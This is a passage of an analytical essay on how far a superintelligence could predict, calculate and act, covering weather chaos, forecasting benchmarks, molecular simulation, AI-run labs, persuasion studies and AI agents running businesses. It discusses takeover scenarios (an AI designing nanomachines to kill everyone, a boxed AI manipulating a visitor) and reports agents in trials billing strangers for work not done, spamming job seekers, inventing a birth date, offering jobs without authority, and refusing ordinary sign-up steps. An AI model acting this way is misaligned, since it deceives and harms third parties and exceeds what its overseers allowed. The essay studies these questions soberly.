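Hassanzadeh and colleagues traced this fault to the training data. The data describe the atmosphere at intervals of an hour or more, on a grid with points tens of kilometres apart, and so leave out the small, fast motions in which errors grow quickest. A network can learn the average effect of those motions on large weather systems without picking up their errors. Pangu-Weather has separate versions that step forward by different amounts of time. The version with 24-hour steps made useful forecasts for 9.3 days.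 In the version with one-hour steps, tiny errors grew much faster, more as the butterfly effect predicts, and the forecasts were useful for only two days. (Taking 24 times as many steps also gives the model's own mistakes more chances to build up.)

The researchers also trained a network to run the weather backwards, and it was accurate for 6.5 days into the past. A physics-based simulation can't do this, because friction and mixing destroy information, much as stirring milk into coffee does. The networks clearly fail to learn some part of how the atmosphere behaves, which makes them better forecasters but poor evidence about how long the real atmosphere is predictable. A superintelligence with better instruments might well add several days to today's forecasts, but there is no good evidence yet that it could add months.

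Averages can be predicted further ahead than the weather on a particular day. Paris will almost certainly be warmer at noon on 14 July 2030 than on the following 14 January, though nobody can say how warm it will be.

### Forecasting human affairs

No one has an equation for politics or the economy from which to calculate λ, so the only way to find out how predictable they are is to score forecasts. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores AI forecasts in rounds of 500 questions. Half come from prediction markets and similar websites, and a program generates the other half from data such as share prices.

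The score starts from the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. If you give an event an 80 per cent chance and it happens, the squared difference is (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04. ForecastBench adjusts for the difficulty of the questions and converts the result to a different scale. According to Epoch AI, 100 on that scale is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess.

The human standard comes from 39 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) found that they were still ahead of every AI model tested. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that in August a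 system from the company Cassi AI scored 76.6 on the market questions, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters.

The comparison has weaknesses. The superforecasters made their predictions once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions had been settled by August 2026, so they and the newest models answered different questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that some of the market questions can be answered with only a database, such as whether a month will be the warmest on record.

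Forecasters also saw a recent market price for each market question, and Dominus calculates that copying it would score about 71. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 did significantly worse than the price. After Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons, none clearly did better, although Cassi AI and the superforecasters came close. The institute's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it.

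The forecasting website Metaculus runs a fairer contest between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Both teams answer the same questions at the same time, and the bots can't see the humans' answers. A score of zero means the teams tied, and a negative score means the humans won.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
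| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The spring result covers 99 questions that all had answers within about five months, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer.

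These results could mean that the best people were already close to the limit, or that AI has only just caught up and will keep improving. Market prices are hard to beat, which favours the first explanation, at least for markets, where traders remove a pattern by trading on it as soon as they notice it. But the bots improved a great deal between mid-2025 and spring 2026, and none of them was a superintelligence. The tests also provide little evidence about long-range forecasts. ForecastBench began in 2024, so nobody has yet scored a five-year forecast on it.

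Choosing between two plans requires conditional forecasts of what each would lead to, which these tests mostly leave out. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that it isn't yet clear how well AI can make such forecasts, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Forecasts for competing plans are hard to score because only one of the plans ever happens.

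### The case that foresight has a low ceiling

Heninger and Johnson argue that a superintelligence would encounter chaos in many of the things people care about, including human behaviour. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a page from the same project, gives an extreme example of a plan that chaos rules out, because no intelligence could foresee the chain of events it depends on. In this plan, an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes a visitor's tone of voice in their next conversation, which starts a series of events that ends with tiny factories killing everyone.

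They also argue that chaos limits how far ahead an AI could predict a brain. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, with errors that typically grow by a factor of 2.7 in less than a second. Where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate possible copy would stop matching the original after about a second. So an AI couldn't find the perfect words to manipulate you by testing thousands of speeches on a simulated copy of you and picking the one that worked.

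This counts against perfect manipulation, but the inference from unpredictable neurons to unpredictable behaviour is weak. Your neurons may fire unpredictably while you still answer to your name and go to work on Monday. AI Impacts accepts that some aspects of human behaviour are predictable some of the time, and that rules of thumb may be the best way to predict them. Con artists manipulate people well enough with rules of thumb, without simulating anybody's brain. AI Impacts suggests checking how far the most skilled human brainwashing can go, but had not done so at the time of writing.

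In a related argument about strategy, summarised by AI Impacts, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman say that great skill helps most in short-term tasks, where detailed prediction is possible. Over longer periods, they argue, the best anyone can do is follow rules of thumb, so a superhuman mind would have less of an advantage. As evidence they cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. If they are right, an AI running a company might do no better than a human chief executive who uses AI advisers for the short-term work.

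AI Impacts thinks the argument is partly right but overstated. Finding good rules of thumb is itself difficult, and intelligence helps. Another possible explanation for the Swedish data is that chief executives also need charm, and few people have both charm and exceptional intelligence. The data also cover only the range of human ability, so they are weak evidence about a mind far outside it. Long-term success often comes from a series of short-term successes. An AI that was better only at tasks lasting a week could still earn money every week and have far more to spend when an unexpected opportunity came up.

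People build bridges and run airlines, so even if chaos is common, it doesn't make planning impossible. To argue from chaos that a superintelligence would do little better than people, a sceptic has to show that people have already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world, which is hard to believe while science is still finding new ones.

### Acting without a long forecast

An agent that can steer a system quickly enough often doesn't need to predict it far ahead. Suppose the pinball player could nudge the ball after every bounce. The error would grow for only one bounce at a time, so a measurement accurate to two millimetres would keep the error within about a centimetre, and the ball could stay among the discs indefinitely. At a metre a second, the ball crosses the gap in a twentieth of a second, which is too fast for a person to react but easy for a computer with a camera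 and something to push the ball with.

Chaos can even let you steer a system with less energy, because small pushes have large effects. In the 1980s, NASA engineers used the chaotic motion caused by the gravity of the Earth and the Moon to send an old spacecraft to a comet with very little fuel. They had to know the spacecraft's position and the equations of its motion accurately. They also had to stay in contact to send corrections, because without them a chaotic system soon drifts away from where you put it.

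Controlling an outcome is harder when someone is working against you, especially if they react faster or act at random. If you choose your moves in rock-paper-scissors by rolling a die, an opponent who can't see the die can't expect to win more than a third of the rounds, however intelligent they are. Choosing patrol times at random protects a guard for the same reason, but only against an intruder who relies on guessing the times.

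Another option is to choose a plan that works whatever happens. You can carry an umbrella without knowing whether it will rain. Heninger notes that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp, which keeps it away from the chaotic part of the table. An attacker who sends 500 fraudulent emails doesn't need to know who will fall for them. If each has an independent one per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99 per cent.

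In a contest, an agent only needs to predict better than its rivals, or just as well but sooner. Alexander notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question. An AI no more accurate than the team could answer thousands of questions a day and revise every answer as news came in.

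## Could calculation replace experiments?

A calculation can replace an experiment if someone knows the laws involved, can work out their consequences in a reasonable time, and knows the starting conditions well enough. Aircraft wing design comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767 but only 11 for the 787, about 25 years later, because computer simulations had already eliminated the rest. Molecules are harder to calculate, and living bodies are much harder. An AI with only a computer could probably make many experiments in chemistry and medicine unnecessary, but there is little evidence that it could do without experiments entirely.

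### Why molecules are hard to simulate

The main law behind chemistry is the Schrödinger equation. It describes electrons with a wavefunction, which is a list that gives a number for every possible arrangement of them. A later essay by titotal on computational physics shows that this list gets long very quickly as the number of electrons grows.

On a grid with ten points along each direction of a box, or 1,000 points in all, the wavefunction of one electron has 1,000 numbers. With two electrons, it has a million, because each position of the first can go with any position of the second. The smallest unit of table salt has 28 electrons, so its wavefunction has 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴, numbers. That is about 10,000 times the number of atoms in the observable universe, just to store the state. If electrons did not affect one another, 28 separate lists of 1,000 numbers would be enough, but they repel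 one another, so where one is likely to be depends on where all the others are.

This count applies to the most direct method, and chemists have better ones. One of them, coupled cluster, usually calculates the energies of ordinary small molecules to within about one kilocalorie per mole, which is accurate enough to predict many reactions. Its running time grows as the seventh power of the molecule's size, so a molecule twice as big takes 128 times as long. No fast method can work for every arrangement of electrons unless P = NP, but the arrangements that matter in practice may well be easier than the worst ones.

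A large quantum computer would help, because it could hold the salt wavefunction in about 280 quantum bits, ten for each electron. It would need many more to correct errors, and finding the lowest-energy state could still be hard.

### What approximations give up

The most popular shortcut is density functional theory, or DFT. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the lowest energy of a group of electrons depends only on their density, which is the average concentration of electrons at each point. Describing the density of the salt on the same grid takes 1,000 numbers instead of 10⁸⁴. But no one knows a practical, exact formula for one term in the energy, which covers the subtler ways electrons avoid each other. The simplest approximation, called LDA, treats the electrons around each point as if they belonged to a cloud of uniform density.

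titotal tests these methods on the band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can move freely through a crystal. It sets the colour of an LED and makes transistors possible. LDA often gets it wrong by a factor of two or more. A more accurate method, called GW, costs more, and its cost grows faster. titotal works out how long each would take on a computer with 128 processor cores, if LDA needed one minute for 100 electrons:

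| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

In a 2006 comparison, even the full version of GW gave band gaps that differed from the measured values by 8 per cent for diamond and 11 per cent for zinc oxide. titotal concludes that no existing method can guarantee an error below 1 per cent for an arbitrary material, and asks how anyone could be sure that an AI would find one that can.

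Asking whether calculation could replace experiments is a good reply to someone who is certain that it would, but a weaker reason to think that it wouldn't. In 2020 a team using the whole of Summit, an American supercomputer, ran GW calculations on more than 10,000 electrons in minutes. There must be some limit to how accurate a calculation can be with a given amount of computing, but nobody has worked out where that limit lies for ordinary materials.

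titotal also points out that real materials aren't ideal, a problem that better methods wouldn't solve. The band gap of a particular block of silicon depends on its temperature, pressure and impurities. Someone has to measure those, possibly with purpose-built equipment, as titotal argued in the essay on the falling apple.

Rough calculations are still useful for choosing what to test. Suppose there are 10,000 candidate materials for a solar cell. A fast simulation can rule out 90 per cent, and a slower one can rule out 90 per cent of the rest, so a laboratory has to make only 100. Small errors in the calculations matter little as long as the best candidates survive.

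A neural network trained on many DFT results can predict the forces between atoms thousands of times faster than DFT, though it reproduces DFT's errors. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft trained a network to supply the missing term in DFT. It learned from calculations on small molecules that required a lot of computing, and it predicted to within about one kilocalorie per mole the energy needed to break such molecules into atoms. Nearly all of its training data came from computers, so an AI without a laboratory could do the same kind of work.

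### Protein structure

Proteins are chains of small molecules called amino acids. Each chain usually folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do. Finding the shape in a laboratory, for example by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, can take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in a contest whose organisers gave out only the chains and withheld the measured shapes. Most of its predictions were about as accurate as the measurements. It has since predicted more than 200 million protein shapes.

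Yudkowsky has pointed out that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and that this objection became rarer after AlphaFold 2. He has a point, because a problem that looked hopeless by direct simulation turned out to have a shortcut.

But AlphaFold 2 learned this shortcut from experiments, using about 170,000 structures that researchers had measured over six decades and an enormous number of protein sequences. If two positions in a chain tend to change together from one species to another, they probably touch when the protein folds, because a change in one has to fit the other. The network learned to combine such clues with the patterns in known shapes. It is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives, and some proteins have no fixed shape to predict.

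AI can predict the shapes of proteins, and it can now design new ones too. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which two Claude models designed small proteins to stick to 15 targets. Claude worked for a day or two at a time with almost no human help, using specialised design programs made by other researchers. Two outside companies then spent weeks making and testing the designs. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 stuck. That is about 27 per cent, compared with a typical rate of 10 to 15 per cent. Claude succeeded on 14 of the 15 targets.

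None of the 90 designs for the last target, a bacterial protein with a smooth surface, was confirmed to work. If each design had independently had the average chance of success, the probability of 90 failures would have been less than one in a trillion. The failures therefore had a common cause, something about the target that the programs got wrong every time. More designs of the same kind would not have helped, and only laboratory tests revealed the problem.

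### From a molecule to a patient

Finding a molecule that sticks to its target is only the first step in making a drug. Torcetrapib, a Pfizer heart drug, blocked its target protein and sharply raised "good" cholesterol, as its designers intended. But Pfizer stopped a trial of about 15,000 patients in December 2006 because 82 of those taking the drug had died, compared with 51 of those not taking it. The drug also raised blood pressure, apparently through an effect unrelated to its target. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market.

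A superintelligence might have predicted torcetrapib's side effect by calculation if someone had already measured the relevant biology. Otherwise it would have to simulate a body well enough to discover an effect nobody knew about, and no one is close to doing that. Such a simulation is hard because a human body has tens of trillions of cells, and people differ in their genes, diets and other medicines.

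### A pattern in the DNA of viruses

In biology, a computer can also search for things nobody has noticed. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found an unusual enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. It resembles CRISPR, a defence system in which bacteria keep snippets of viral DNA between repeated sequences and use the snippets to recognise and cut the same viruses later. Scientists have turned CRISPR into a tool for editing genes.

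Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to look for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA (Constantin, 2026, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*). The search covered a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters and took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions. One agent carried out each task and a second reviewed it. The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and wrote 19 reports for people to read. An agent found the CRISPR-like system outside the main line of the search, when it was reading the raw DNA next to the gene for one enzyme and saw a repeating pattern "by eye".

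An algorithm had already searched such databases and found nearly 200 new kinds of CRISPR system in 2023, according to MIT News. But Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in Anthropic's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, that ordinary search programs look for features someone has chosen in advance. They miss oddities that nobody thought to specify, so an expert usually has to look through the results, and here Claude did some of that work.

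The agents could not find out what the system does. Human scientists did all the laboratory work and found that the virus copies the repeats into separate short pieces of RNA, but they haven't shown that the enzyme is active. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026, updated 28 October), still lists the function as unknown. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports one biologist's complaint that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery is working out what it does.

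Someone else may also have found it first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen says that his team had studied the enzymes for four years and known about the repeats for more than a year. The team hadn't published this, but had shared unpublished material with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't see them. Mestre does not allege deliberate copying. He thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than the announcement suggests, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). Yoon and colleagues say that the search ran without human intervention and that people directed the later analysis. Nobody outside has been able to compare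 the two sets of evidence.

The history of CRISPR gives some idea of how long it can take to get from an observation to a working tool. Japanese researchers noticed repeated DNA sequences in bacteria in 1987. In 2005 three groups compared the DNA between the repeats with sequence databases, found matches to viruses, and suggested that it was part of a bacterial immune system. An experiment on yoghurt bacteria confirmed this in 2007, and the gene-editing tool followed in 2012. The crucial guess came from a computer search, so a better thinker might have made it sooner, but only after somebody had sequenced the viruses.

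### Amodei's limiting factors

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that biology is short of good ideas, and gives CRISPR as an example. He writes that scientists knew about CRISPR in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize it could edit genes. This is a little unfair, because in the 1980s they knew only about the repeated DNA sequences that CRISPR is named after.

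The main idea of Dario Amodei's essay is the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much being smarter helps when other things stay the same. He introduces it with the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots and gains nothing from hiring more pilots once it runs out of planes (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, 2024). Amodei then asks what will run out when intelligence is plentiful. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, lists five answers: experiments take time, some problems need data that nobody has, some systems are too complex to predict, people may object or the law may require their involvement, and physical laws set absolute limits.

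Amodei thinks AI will increasingly find ways around most of these limits over time, and that only the physical laws are absolute. For example, an AI could design an experiment on cells that makes one on animals unnecessary, or invent an instrument that collects data faster. He expects AI to make biological discoveries at least ten times as fast, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. The AI in his forecast also directs laboratory work through people and robots, so this isn't a forecast of what calculation alone could achieve.

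Some readers thought this too cautious, since a much smarter AI might get round the obstacles in ways Amodei can't think of. The more common objection is that experiments, trials and construction will limit how fast progress can go. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics. A computer can check a proposed proof at almost no cost, so an AI can generate huge numbers of proofs and keep the correct ones. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer.

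They disagree about how much AI can reduce the time spent waiting for experiments. Suppose a ten-year project consists of six years of thinking and four of waiting for experiments. If thinking took no time at all, the project would still take four years, making it only 2.5 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, the AI would also have to eliminate three of the four years of waiting. So Amodei's forecast depends much less on how fast AI can think than on how many experiments it can avoid, shorten or run side by side.

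### How far can a trial shrink?

Clinical trials are the hardest case, but Amodei makes a good argument that many are slow because the drugs hardly work. If a disease kills 10 per cent of patients within five years and a drug cuts that to 8 per cent, a trial needs about 3,200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the drug cuts it to 2 per cent, about 130 in each group are enough. A smarter designer who found more effective drugs would therefore need smaller trials.

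The trial might still take years, because researchers have to wait for outcomes such as deaths. Doctors can sometimes use an early sign instead, such as a shrinking tumour, but early signs can mislead, as they did with torcetrapib. A better drug doesn't make rare side effects easier to find either. To be 95 per cent sure of seeing at least one case of a reaction that affects one patient in 10,000, researchers have to give the drug to about 30,000 people.

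Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine on 13 January 2020, within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, after a trial with 30,000 volunteers. Eleven months was very fast by past standards, partly because the vaccine worked so well. But the design had taken only days, so a superintelligence that did it in a second would have saved only those days. It could have saved more time by speeding up the trial and the factories, or by doing years earlier the research that made such a quick design possible.

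### Laboratories run by AI

If an AI can't avoid experiments, it can still choose them well. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and asked it to find a cheaper recipe for making proteins outside living cells, in a mixture of the molecules that cells use. The model designed a batch of experiments, robots ran them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. According to R&D World, the laboratory ran 36,000 experiments over six months. Shetty reported in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the best recipe cost 40 per cent less per gram than the previous best and produced 27 per cent more protein.

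OpenAI says such a mixture is hard to improve by intuition alone because its many ingredients affect one another. If it had 20 ingredients and five possible amounts of each, there would be about 10¹⁴ recipes, and testing them all at 200 a day would take over a billion years, so the model's choices clearly mattered. But the model didn't work out the recipe in advance, and it needed a great many experiments to achieve a moderate gain on one fluorescent protein. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations significant.

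Aspuru-Guzik (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, measured how much work well-chosen experiments save on a smaller problem. An AI agent looked for the best chemical for one step in making a dye. In a replay of recorded data, it reached the best option at about its seventh measurement, compared with an average of 14.5 for measurements in random order. Cutting the number by about half is useful, but the agent still needed measurements. The saving is relative to random choice, not to the choices of a skilled chemist.

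Analysing results sometimes takes longer than measuring them. In a second test in Anthropic's report on protein design, Claude Opus 5 analysed the raw files from two instruments that chemists use to identify a compound and check its purity. The instruments take a few minutes per sample. Claude finished in 23 minutes and found a purity of 96.4 per cent, compared with the laboratory's 96.33. The laboratory's report had arrived four days after the first measurement, mostly because the sample had to wait in a queue.

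These laboratories still need people. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes automated laboratories that work around the clock on problems from battery chemistry to cancer therapies. Graduate students fix the robots, and people also build them and deliver the chemicals. Better robots would loosen these practical limits, but they would not speed up a cell that takes a day to divide.

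### Machines designed without trial

The boldest claim about replacing experiments concerns molecular nanotechnology, tiny machines that would build things by putting molecules in exact positions. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986). The chemist Richard Smalley objected that the machines' "fingers" would be too fat to handle single atoms and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied that his designs didn't use such fingers, and that enzymes already assemble molecules without them. Living cells prove that some molecular machines are possible, but not that Drexler's kind is, or that anyone could design one without a long series of failures, since cells themselves evolved through billions of years of trial and error.

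Yudkowsky has described a superintelligence that designs such machines on a computer, gets an unsuspecting person to make the first ones, and uses them to kill everybody at once. The designs would have to work almost the first time. titotal divides the plan into five steps and asks whether an AI could calculate each one well enough to succeed with hardly any experiments. Persuading someone to help looks easy. Designing a protein machine that builds other machines looks unlikely to work, because the AI would have to predict how it moves, reacts and responds to signals, as well as its shape. titotal estimates a more than 99 per cent chance that at least one step cannot practically be calculated, but stresses that the judgements about individual steps are guesses.

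Suppose a machine needs 20 new parts, and whether one works doesn't affect whether the others do. If each part has a 27 per cent chance of working first time, like Claude's protein designs, the whole machine has about four chances in a trillion of doing so. If each part has a 95 per cent chance, the machine has a 36 per cent chance. The AI would therefore have to be far more reliable than anything that exists, at a harder task than designing proteins that stick to a target.

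Some readers of titotal's essay correctly replied that an engineer can work without an exact simulation if the design tolerates errors. Bridges, for example, stand up because engineers make them stronger than the calculations require. But engineers learned how much stronger to make them from earlier bridges that fell down, and nobody has that experience with nanofactories. titotal also accepts that an AI could run experiments, or choose a plan that needs fewer. Experiments would take time and give people more chances to notice what the AI was doing.

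## What could it do in the world through a network connection?

Through a network connection, an AI can talk to people, buy things, hire workers and operate other computers, so it can ask or pay someone to run an experiment it needs. AI models could do all of these things in 2026, but not equally well. They changed strangers' political opinions more than elite debaters did, and they helped attackers break into computers faster and more cheaply. They were still poor at running a business, and physical work they paid for took as long as it would for any other customer.

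### Persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), the largest study of AI persuasion, had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 issues. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the results with those of people whom no model had tried to persuade. A conversation lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by 9.4 points, or by 15.2 among people who had disagreed with the statement at the start.

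The researchers tried eight strategies, including telling stories and appealing to the person's moral values. Giving a lot of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on average. This is evidence against the idea that an AI could persuade anyone by finding their particular weakness, although the models knew only a few facts about each person.

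Greater persuasiveness usually came with lower accuracy. Combining the best model, training and instructions would move opinion by an estimated 15.9 points. In those conversations the AI made about 22 checkable claims instead of the usual six, and 30 per cent of them were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent overall. But the false claims don't seem to have made the AI more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive. The errors may just result from making so many claims.

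A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
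| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The AI won mainly by writing more. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to short replies at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, which suggests that its arguments were not beyond human ability. Reading speed also limits the AI's advantage, because someone who reads 250 words a minute needs about 70 seconds to read a 294-word reply, however quickly the AI wrote it.

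These effects are large for a single conversation, but 52 per cent of the people who began by opposing the AI's position still did not support it afterwards. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. It is also much easier to persuade people to give away part of a small bonus than to hand over their savings.

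A superintelligence might be far more persuasive than these models, but the 2025 study gives only weak support for that. Across all its models, those trained with ten times as much computing were about 1.6 points more persuasive. If that trend continued, a million times as much computing would add about ten points. It may not continue, since it did not appear reliably among commercial models. Changes in the later stages of training mattered more, making one version of GPT-4o 3.5 points more persuasive than another of the same size.

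Neither study tested a long relationship. The participants were paid to talk to a stranger by text, and most people wouldn't spend 14 minutes (the typical length in the 2026 study) arguing about policy with a program. Someone who talks to the same AI every day for a year might be easier or harder to influence. An AI that can approach a million people doesn't need a method that works on everybody. But it does need a way to reach them, and websites and messaging services increasingly check who their users are.

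### Earning money

An AI with money could pay people to do things it couldn't persuade them to do for free. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop in the company's San Francisco office that a Claude model ran with help from the firm Andon Labs. The first version was good at finding suppliers but lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling metal cubes at a loss. The shop mostly stopped having loss-making weeks after newer models took over, with better tools and a requirement to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

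The shop still needed a lot of human help. People stocked the shelves, delivered the goods and dealt with the AI's mistakes. The AI was ready to agree to a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, it offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, although that was below California's minimum wage and the AI had no authority to hire anyone.

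Models do much better at running businesses in simulations than in the real world. On Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates a year of running a vending machine business, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven leading models each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing in 72 hours. One sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it hadn't done, and the researchers cancelled them. Another collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Almost all the models paused their own work for most of the 72 hours.

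In the latest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 per business and stricter rules than in earlier trials. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the models had bank accounts, debit cards and web hosting, but could not send unsolicited messages and had to deliver within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money.

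| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first by doing very little. Fable sold things such as funeral programmes and energy reports for builders, but spent too much on advertising. Only 1.7 per cent of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought anything, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people. Its sales covered only about two-fifths of its costs, which were about $1,710, excluding the cost of running the models. At 4 per cent, the same spending would have brought in about $1,640, nearly enough to cover those costs. Many businesses that people start also lose money in their first three days.

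A longer trial has gone no better so far. Since April 2026 an AI called Luna has run Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco. A visitor in September found no customers and mounting losses.

An AI's work is still valuable despite these results. Companies pay billions of dollars a year to use models, but the money goes to the developers. An AI is most useful inside a business that already has customers, accounts and a reputation, and it struggles when it has to build all of these itself. A superintelligence would presumably choose better products and write better advertisements, but strangers would still need time to learn to trust a new company.

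### Hiring people

An AI can hire people to do physical work for it. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents search for workers by skill, location and price, and post jobs that software can't do. The website holds the payment until the work is done. By July more than 776,000 people had signed up, according to the company's figures in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). The news site Semafor counted more than 11,000 advertisements, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. An agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

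Signing up is much easier than getting work done. Landes describes in *Rent-a-Human* an early task that offered $40 for collecting a parcel from a post office. Thirty people applied, but the task was still unfinished. An Ars Technica reporter worked on the site for two days and "didn't make a single cent", according to the headline of *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

A worker hired by an AI agent doesn't know who is behind the job, and the agent can't see whether the worker has done it. A photograph helps, but it may be old or fake. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) asks how a website could check such evidence without spying on workers, and who is responsible if an agent's instructions turn out to be illegal or dangerous. Harmful jobs are also hard to screen out because they can be split into tasks that each look harmless. *Security Risks of AI Agents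 Hiring Humans* (2026) points out that criminals used to need risky personal contacts to find helpers, and that a website with an automatic hiring system removes much of that difficulty.

Identity is a problem for an AI even in ordinary business. In Andon Labs' December trial, GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and asked for human help 21 times. Some sign-up forms required a date of birth, which a program doesn't have. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to invent one, but Gemini 4 Neon did so twice.

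Managing people is another skill. Luna, an AI store manager, recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it wrote. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out.

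An AI can also buy from companies that make things to order. A second agent in Anthropic's shop designed T-shirts and stress balls and ordered them from suppliers, and many sold at a decent profit. Contract laboratories run tests and make DNA for paying customers, though many of the firms that make DNA check both the customer and the order. The AI still has to wait for the work to be done. In the protein tests described earlier, Claude finished its designs in a day or two, but the outside companies took weeks to make and test them.

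Written instructions may also leave out something essential. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. The only teams that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one and who knew things they hadn't thought to write down, such as how long a particular wire could be. An AI could reduce this problem by watching through a camera and correcting the worker at each step, but it would still have to know what to look for, and much of that knowledge has never been on the internet.

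### Attacks on software

A program needs the least outside help when it works on other software. It can try something on a computer, see the result within seconds and try again, without waiting for a delivery or paying anyone.

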